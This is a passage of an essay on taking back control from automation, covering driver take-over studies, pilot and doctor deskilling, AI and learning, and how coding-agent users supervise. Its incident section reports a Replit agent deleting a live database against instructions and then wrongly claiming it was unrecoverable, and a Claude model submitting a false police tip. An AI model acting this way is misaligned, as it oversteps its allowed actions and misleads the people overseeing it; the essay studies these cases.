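| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| A request by sound instead of by light alone (few studies) | −1.41 seconds |

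Drivers take longer to take back control when they are given more time, because they choose to use it. In the slowest case, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds. When people have no reason to hurry, they check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, as they should.

The effect of a hand-held device is easier to explain, since the driver has to put it down first. The estimates agree that this adds time but differ on how much. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which each factor multiplies the take-over time. For an urgent situation with an audible request and a driver looking at a fixed screen, the model gives 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the device instead, that time is multiplied by e^0.231, or about 1.26, which gives 2.71 seconds. The added 0.56 seconds is less than half of the 1.33 seconds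 from the paired comparisons. Even in 0.56 seconds, a car at motorway speed travels about 20 metres.

The overall mean of 2.72 seconds probably understates how long a driver would take to respond after six months without a take-over request. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded take-overs were not a driver's first. The mean also leaves out drivers who never reacted, and nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

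### Why a fast reaction is not a good take-over

Many studies measured take-over time only until the driver had turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. This shows that the driver responded, but not that the response was right. The flying pilot of Air France 447 would have done very well on this measure because he took over in a few seconds, but his nose-up inputs then stalled the aircraft.

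Speed can even be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or swerved dangerously. An earlier review that they summarise found that people with longer time budgets took over more slowly and better, and considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another settled on ten. The gap between 2.72 seconds and seven or ten is roughly the time a driver needs to find out what is happening around the car. (Liang (2025) credits the meta-analysis itself with showing that longer budgets improve take-overs, but it measured only time. The evidence on quality comes from the work it reviews.)

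For this reason, Zhang and colleagues would rather have sensors with a longer range, so that drivers don't have to take over quickly. They don't think designers should aim for a low take-over time.

### The transition demand

UN Regulation 157 takes a similar approach to Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and let the person look away. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. According to the text on MarkLines, the system must manage every situation while it is active, including its own failures, and the driver can override it at any time. When it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over, it must immediately suspend whatever the driver was watching on the car's screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must be able to stop by itself.

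Blanking the screens helps the driver notice the request. The car then keeps driving, normally for at least ten seconds before it begins its own stop, which gives the driver time to understand the situation. If the four steps never happen, the car stops automatically. The crew of Air France 447 got much less help, because their autopilot sounded the alarm only as it disconnected. But the rule on screens applies only to the car's own displays, not to a phone in the driver's hand, which is the distraction that the experiments most clearly link to slow take-overs.

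A car also travels further in ten seconds at higher speeds. The first version of the regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, at which a car travels 167 metres in that time. Since January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the limit has been 130 km/h, at which it travels 361 metres. To give the driver the same ten seconds' warning at the higher speed, the car has to recognise the end of its operating domain more than twice as far ahead.

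### Fewer cars to take over from

In late 2026 it is hard to buy a car that makes a transition demand. BMW began selling eyes-off driving in the 7 Series in March 2024, for an extra €6,000. It worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes (heise, *Autonomous Driving*). BMW decided to drop it from the facelifted model due in April 2026 (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). In November BMW was still not offering it and blamed weak demand, though development continues (Padeanu, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

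Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz, which pulled out before BMW, withdrew Drive Pilot in January 2026. It had been the only eyes-off system for private cars in the United States, and the withdrawal was supposedly temporary. Before BMW withdrew its own system, heise knew of no other carmaker that offered one, so new cars with eyes-off driving no longer appear to be on sale in Germany or the United States. Carscoops describes a similar retreat at Stellantis.

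Other carmakers are preparing to enter the market. General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei, China, and wants to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

The retreat doesn't show that drivers couldn't manage the handovers. S&P Global (2026) describes systems that needed expensive sensors and computers, worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h until recently, and regularly switched themselves off. Few people would pay €6,000 for that, however well they could take over. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) adds that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved", which is probably fair, since a low speed limit is one way to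 manage it.

Mercedes and BMW are now concentrating on systems that the driver has to supervise. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) reviews one that Mercedes sells as "Level 2++", in which drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations without switching the system off. With these systems, the problem for drivers is once again watching for rare errors rather than taking over suddenly.

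### Picking up half-finished work

Few of these numbers apply to the quarterly report. The report can wait, so it doesn't matter whether the analyst reacts in two seconds or twenty, and the analyst has time to get a feel for the work, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before a shift.

The analyst will need that time, because the effort of the handover shifts to the second step. To continue the report, the analyst has to find out what the agent did, why it did it, and what state it left things in. A log can show what the agent did, if the analyst is willing to read it. The reason can be harder to identify. For example, the agent may have excluded one region's sales because the data looked incomplete or because it misread a heading, and the finished table would look the same either way.

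The state of the work is the easiest of the three to forget. Suppose the analyst stops the agent after it has removed 140 of the 300 duplicate refunds. If the analyst restarts the removal from the top, and the routine deletes one copy of every refund on its list, it will delete the 140 genuine refunds whose duplicates are already gone. A car is safe once it has stopped on the hard shoulder, but an agent can be paused safely only at certain points in its work, because stopping halfway through a change to two databases may leave them inconsistent with each other.

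Research on interruptions gives some idea of how long people take to rebuild context. The most quoted figure comes from *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), for which Gloria Mark and colleagues observed 24 office workers. The workers took about 25 minutes on average to return to an interrupted task, but they spent most of that time on other tasks, so the figure is a poor measure of how long they needed to rebuild context. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), by Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber, is more useful. It analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers, who started editing within a minute of coming back in only about one session in ten. Usually they looked through other parts of the code first.

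Those programmers were returning to their own work. Someone who takes over from an agent never did the work and can't recall it, so the delay could be longer. It could also be shorter, because an agent, unlike a programmer's memory, can produce a written summary on request. But that summary comes from the system whose work is in doubt. If the agent hasn't detected that it counted the refunds twice, the summary won't include the error.

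Evidence from AI-written code points the same way but is getting old. In *Expectation vs. Experience* (2022), Priyan Vaithilingam and colleagues gave 24 programmers tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested pieces of code. Most liked it, but it didn't reliably make them faster or more successful, partly because they had trouble understanding and debugging code they hadn't written. Current agents write far better code, so people need to take over less often. But agents also write much more code at a time and work unattended for longer, so a person who does take over has more to reconstruct. It isn't yet known how these two effects balance. Researchers could find out by stopping agents at random points and timing how long people take to continue the work correctly.

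### When the agent stops first

An agent can spare its user some of this reconstruction by stopping before it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how often this happens in Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These were the most common reasons on each side:

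| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
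| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Few of these are handovers in the driving sense, where a car issues a transition demand and the person gets the whole task back. When an agent asks which of two approaches to use, the person makes one decision and the agent carries on. Only two of the users' reasons for interrupting, together 14% of interruptions, clearly involve a person taking over the work.

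A good question also includes the context needed to answer it. If an agent asks, "These refunds appear in both quarters. Should I remove them from the second?", the analyst learns that there is a problem and most of what they need to understand it. They can answer without having followed the previous hour of work, much as they could if a colleague had asked. When Air France 447's autopilot disconnected, by contrast, the pilots got an alarm but no explanation.

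But an agent can ask only about what it finds doubtful. If it counts the refunds twice and has no doubt about the total, it won't ask, just as the car in Tempe gave no alert while it still placed the pedestrian outside its path. Users supplied context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, the largest share, so people do catch at least some problems that the agent hasn't raised. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the reasons in the table itself, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than their order.

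### When the work can't wait

Pausing can't protect some of the work that agents do. Trading is the extreme case, even with ordinary software. On 1 August 2012, a faulty installation made the system at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, flood the stock market with unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading, or some $10 million a minute, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it.

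Before trading began, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the orders were going out, staff knew something was wrong and tried to fix it before they understood the cause. They removed the new software from seven servers where it was working properly, which caused even more orders to go out. As on Air France 447, people acted quickly and left themselves less time to take back control.

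On most live systems the damage builds up more slowly. If the shop takes 100 orders an hour and the agent's bad fix spoils all of them, a programmer who steps in after six minutes has ten orders to correct, while one who finds out the next morning, ten hours later, has a thousand. The handover doesn't fail at any single moment, but every minute spent on any of the four steps spoils more orders. The programmer can greatly reduce the damage by restoring the old version first and working out what went wrong afterwards. This reverses the usual advice to understand before acting, and it works only if the shop has already made sure that the old version is safe to restore.

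Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action may be larger. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would include at least one 55% of the time. In practice, irreversible actions surely cluster, since a report needs sending only once. But almost half of the actions in the sample came from software engineering, where people have spent decades building ways to undo things, and sales or finance departments may have fewer ways to do so.

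### A deleted database and a false tip

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and posting about it. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes. Lemkin learned of the deletion only afterwards.

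Being able to pause the agent didn't help Lemkin, because a deletion takes moments and left him almost no time to step in. The agent then wrongly reported that the database could not be restored. Lemkin tried to restore it anyway and succeeded, but if he had relied on the agent for context, he might have given up on data that was still there. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use during development from the live ones. This removes much of the need for a person to step in, though it doesn't help anyone do so faster.

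A year later, a much smaller action went unnoticed for much longer. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this among other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Fortune reported that month, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

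A phone call would have corrected the false tip on the first day, and probably at any time before a detective acted on it. That is a generous time budget by office standards, but the four steps can't begin until somebody notices the problem, and here noticing and reporting it took two months. The tip did little damage because it ended up marked as spam, which was luck rather than a result of Anthropic's own supervision. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which, like Replit's change, reduces what an agent can do while nobody is watching.

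For work that can wait, then, the useful number is the delay between an error and its discovery. Suppose the agent counts the refunds twice at four on Friday afternoon, and the quarterly report goes to investors automatically at nine on Monday morning. The nominal time budget is 65 hours. If the analyst goes home at five and nobody looks at the report over the weekend, only one of those hours is usable. If the analyst then needs two hours to work out what the agent did, the handover fails, even though the agent has been idle since Friday.

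## Keeping the skill to step in

Those two hours are enough only if the analyst can still work out what went wrong. After two years of delegating the reports, the analyst may need much longer, or may not notice that anything is wrong with the doubled refunds.

People call this deskilling, a word that covers three effects. Bainbridge described how experienced people lose a skill they no longer use and how newcomers never gain it. The third effect is a loss of judgement alone. An experienced analyst may still build a spreadsheet just as quickly but no longer sense that a refund total is too high. This effect is the easiest to overlook because the part of the work that colleagues can see still looks good.

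### What pilots keep and what they lose

Aviation researchers have found that pilots who stop flying can lose judgement sooner than manual skill. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, pilots learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. US rules fit this pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but may not fly on instruments after six months away.

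Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to see what they could still do without automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. A second pilot sat beside each of them and followed orders, but didn't point out problems as a real colleague would.

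All 16 pilots had once trained thoroughly in flying by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally. They mostly flew well this way. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases by hand and 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

They did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally stores the route and moves on to the next point automatically. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. They struggled when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

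The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that warns crews about them:

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading display skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

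The airspeed fault resembles the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Nearly every pilot eventually found the cause, but half set off the stall warning at least four times. In all three cases, the pilots usually noticed that something was wrong, perhaps because they knew they were in a test.

Casner and colleagues conclude that thinking skills fade when automation takes over the thinking. Their experiment can't quite show this, because they hadn't tested the same pilots years earlier and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing strange faults. But the researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56). This fits the idea that pilots stay in practice only if they follow the automation's work.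 With only 16 pilots, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .8. It may also reflect less able pilots daydreaming more.

Manual flying skills can fade too. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing on basic instruments. They found that the pilots' level of practice and training had a significant effect on their performance.

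### Orders to practise

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert asking airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors (AVweb, *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*). The alert recommended turning off the autopilot when the workload was low, including during some cruise flight, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2013). But it excluded airspace between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where airliners cruise only 1,000 feet apart and normally have to leave the autopilot on. The flying pilot of Air France 447 lacked practice flying by hand at those heights. Pilots can't get that practice on ordinary flights, so they have to get it in a simulator.

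The FAA repeated its advice in 2017 and cautioned that airlines should set quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, only if they have scientific evidence for them. A longer FAA circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers hand-flying, managing automation and monitoring together. The European regulator, EASA, also wants a balance between automation and manual skill, but says its recommendations are not mandatory. The law does require airline pilots to complete recurrent training and proficiency checks, and airlines do much of both in simulators.

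The evidence that these remedies work is weaker than the advice implies. Haslbeck and colleagues' result suggests that practice helps with manual flying. Casner and colleagues' findings on judgement are less encouraging. Seven of their 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and these seven handled the three faults no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those failures rather than how to investigate a new one.

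They also doubt that the most common kind of hand-flying is enough. Many pilots turn off the autopilot but keep the flight director, which works out the control inputs and displays them for the pilot to follow. These pilots practise handling the controls without having to decide which inputs to make. Similarly, an analyst who rewrites an agent's conclusions in their own words practises the writing but leaves the analysis to the agent.

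### Endoscopists without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using one on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 19 of the centres' doctors performed when they weren't using it. The doctors were experts, averaging almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

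In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop. The later group also had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen if anything. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

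Poland also suspended its screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists, so the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Such explanations are more likely because, in the paper's own results, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI on, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone.

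*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have now reported a null result to weigh against the existing evidence, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that is quicker to record than adenomas but less well validated.

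| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. A modest loss of skill is still possible, particularly because some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in detection without AI, although the experience doctors gained over that time may have hidden one.

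Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because, when they were tested, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish drop was real, it may therefore have been a temporary change in habits or effort. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is different from losing the ability to recognize an adenoma.

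The right remedy depends on why the doctors missed growths, even though the cause makes no difference to the patient. The Polish doctors were doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, which is far more unaided practice than any company is likely to give its analysts. If using AI still made them worse at finding growths, setting aside days without it is not enough to prevent such a decline.

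### Programmers who never learn

Experiments on beginners, who have no skill to lose, are stronger because researchers can assign learners to groups at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

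The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the marks, though the paper's headline figure is 17%. They weren't significantly faster either, because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. A likely reason is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

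Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
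| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The best and fourth-best approaches look almost the same from outside because the AI writes the code in both, but in the best one the programmer then tries to understand it. However, the best score comes from only two people, and everyone chose their own approach, so keener programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The experiment also lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents require even less from the user, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

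Later experiments have found much the same. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computer science students three programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it straight afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot little between the two tests, so the students with ChatGPT probably hadn't taken in the material to begin with.

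*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant that was then taken away without warning. In the first experiment, people who'd had the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for those who had worked alone. That comparison was flawed because the rules for excluding weak participants worked differently in the two groups. An experiment with 585 people fixed the flaw and found a smaller gap, with 71% for people who'd had the assistant and 77% for those who hadn't. The gap was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers (65%), while those who had asked for hints (76%) did about as well as those without AI. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so these people had more likely missed some practice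 or lost the will to try.

By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that people who studied with AI did better on a later test without it, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. AI access also made people more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated that score. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that the gains went mainly to participants who had the AI explain concepts, and that those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainee endoscopists who learned with AI detection later did better than conventionally trained ones, but the study was retrospective and included only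 six endoscopists.

Fan's review of such work finds that effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and tend to depend on how much of the thinking people did themselves. A trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand school students provides the best evidence that a tool's design can change these effects. A standard chatbot improved students' results in maths practice by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores.

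Studies that follow people for years are rare, and they can't assign people at random. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an online maths platform to compare problems that AI can easily solve with problems it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on the AI-solvable problems, relative to the others, in later supervised tests. In unsupervised tests they did better on the AI-solvable problems, and their odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A manager who sees only finished reports could miss a decline in skill, just as a teacher who sees only the unsupervised scores could.

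### Skills that nobody will miss

None of this matters if the lost skill is no longer needed. Drivers who learn in an automatic car never learn to change gear, and they are no less safe for it. If the automatic gearbox breaks, the car stops and a mechanic repairs it, so the driver doesn't have to change gear by hand.

A skill is worth keeping for emergencies only if a person must still catch or repair the machine's failures and nobody else can do it in time. Changing gears meets neither condition. The radio navigation in Casner and colleagues' experiment is a borderline case, since an airliner normally carries more than one navigation computer and controllers with radar can guide a lost crew. Making sense of false airspeed readings clearly meets both conditions, because nobody on the ground can do it for the pilots.

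An analyst who uses an agent no longer needs to be good at adding up columns, just as a driver of an automatic car doesn't need to be good at changing gear. But the analyst still needs to know that a refund can appear in two quarters, as long as the agent sometimes gets this wrong and the auditors won't see the report until spring. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz. They left out questions about writing code, partly because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes, and kept questions about finding errors and understanding the design.

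The "somebody else" can also be a machine. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automatic check caught far more of them than the testers did, so reading commands one by one may be becoming a skill people can do without, like changing gears. People still need it for now, because the check missed about one in nine dangerous commands.

The person who steps in can also be a colleague. A company with thirty analysts might need only two who can rebuild a report from the accounts, if failures are rare and come one at a time. But if all thirty use the same agent and it mishandles refunds in every report at the end of a quarter, those two will have thirty reports to repair in one week. Someone will also have to train their successors, since they will eventually retire.

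### Who pays for the practice

Routine work used to pay for much of that training. Suppose a junior analyst earns €40,000 in the first year, takes up €10,000 worth of a senior colleague's time, and does routine work worth €35,000. Training the analyst then costs the company €15,000. Over the following years, the trained analyst will be worth €60,000 more to the company than it pays them. If there is an even chance that a rival hires the analyst before those years begin, the company can expect €30,000 back on average, a gain of €15,000 after the cost of training.

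Now an agent can do the same routine work for €5,000, so the junior's work is worth only that much to the company, and the cost of training rises to €45,000. The company stops hiring juniors, although a trained analyst would still be worth €60,000 to somebody.

In general, let c be the net cost of training, V the later gain to whichever company employs the trained worker, and s the chance that the worker stays. One company gains from training if

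sV > c,

but companies as a group gain whenever V > c. Economists have long known about the gap between the two. The usual way to close it is for juniors to accept low pay while they learn. Here the junior would have to start on €25,000 instead of €40,000, which many people can't afford. Agents widen the problem by raising c, though they could also raise V if one trained person can supervise much more work. If agents stopped needing anyone to catch their errors, V would shrink and the company would be right not to train.

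Fan cites economic models by Ide, by Garicano and Rayo, and by Afrouzi and colleagues in which automating entry-level tasks deprives juniors of the experience of doing them. Early studies also find that companies that adopt AI have been hiring fewer juniors. This fits the arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that training is being lost as a result, and companies may be cutting junior jobs for other reasons.

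Airlines face a milder version of the problem because regulators require all of them to give pilots recurrent training and checks. An airline can't undercut its rivals by skipping simulator sessions, and a rival that hires its pilots has to keep testing them too. The benefit of practice also fades, so most of it goes to the airline that paid for the training. The rule is still needed because passengers bear much of the harm from an unprepared crew, and because skipping a month of practice always saves money but almost never causes an accident.

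It is hard to find a company or profession outside aviation that requires regular practice without AI. In medicine, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum for the safe use of AI in 2026, but it doesn't oblige hospitals to pay for training. Competitive programming comes closer, since its leading contests ban AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces, where nobody enforces such a ban. Signs of reliance on AI during practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had made the rosters of elite contests. This is probably because having to qualify without AI filters out people who let it do their practice for them. Such contests show who has the skill and give people who want to qualify a reason to acquire it, but they don't pay for anyone's training.

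A company could borrow the idea by having each analyst prepare one quarterly report a year without the agent, or find errors that a colleague has planted in an old one. It would have to supervise the exercise. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers solved the problem only by switching to a platform where they could record screens.

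## How users move from approving steps to delegating tasks

Analysts rarely have to be told to give an agent more work, though their company may have to order them to practise without one. Usage records kept by companies that sell agents show people moving from approving single actions towards delegating whole tasks. It is less clear from these records whether people still supervise the work once they stop approving each action.

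### What changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code has the most detailed figures. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval, which lets the agent run without permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

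Anthropic thinks that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. An experienced analyst might skip all forty prompts, check on the agent occasionally, and stop it when they see it has opened last year's accounts.

Interruptions may have risen partly because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer reject a bad action there and have to interrupt the agent instead. The two figures are also averages over many users, so they can't show that the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt. Both averages would rise if some users let the agent run unwatched while others watched it more and more closely.

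Most turns are too short to leave unattended, and the median stayed near 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic attributes it partly to growing trust and more ambitious tasks. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

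Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users therefore don't necessarily interrupt more as they gain experience, though a count per session is hard to compare with a rate per turn.

The study also covers the public interface through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the lower figure on complex tasks is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. A person who reads the finished result carefully may be supervising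 a long task well, even if they took no part in most of its steps.

### Selection, defaults and habit

The users with 750 sessions may never have changed their approval habits. The study's figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Few new users become that active. Suppose that of 100 new users, 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If 5 of the 20 and 60 of the 80 give up on the agent, 15 of the remaining 35 use automatic approval. The share rises from 20% to 43% although nobody has changed their behavior. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

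Default settings are another possible explanation, as Anthropic acknowledges. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, and some beginners may not have got round to it. Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic has used its automatic check in place of most approval prompts for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, has done something similar for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's version interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

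New users therefore now begin with few prompts, before they have had a chance to build trust. Anthropic could test the effect of this change by comparing people who signed up in the week before 14 August with people who signed up in the week after. If users settle on the amount of supervision they think the agent needs, the two groups should have similar settings after a few hundred sessions. If they mostly keep the settings they started with, Anthropic has largely decided the amount of supervision for them.

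Habit could also explain the change. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter for a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. A rule that allows commands can outlast the task it was meant for, so someone who allows Python in order to run one harmless script has also allowed a later script that deletes files.

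A survey of 203 developers who use agents supports the idea that habit matters. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. If developers mainly matched an agent's autonomy to the stakes, we would expect the activity to matter much more. Still, 51% of developers gave agents a high degree of autonomy in documentation, compared with 39% in security and compliance.

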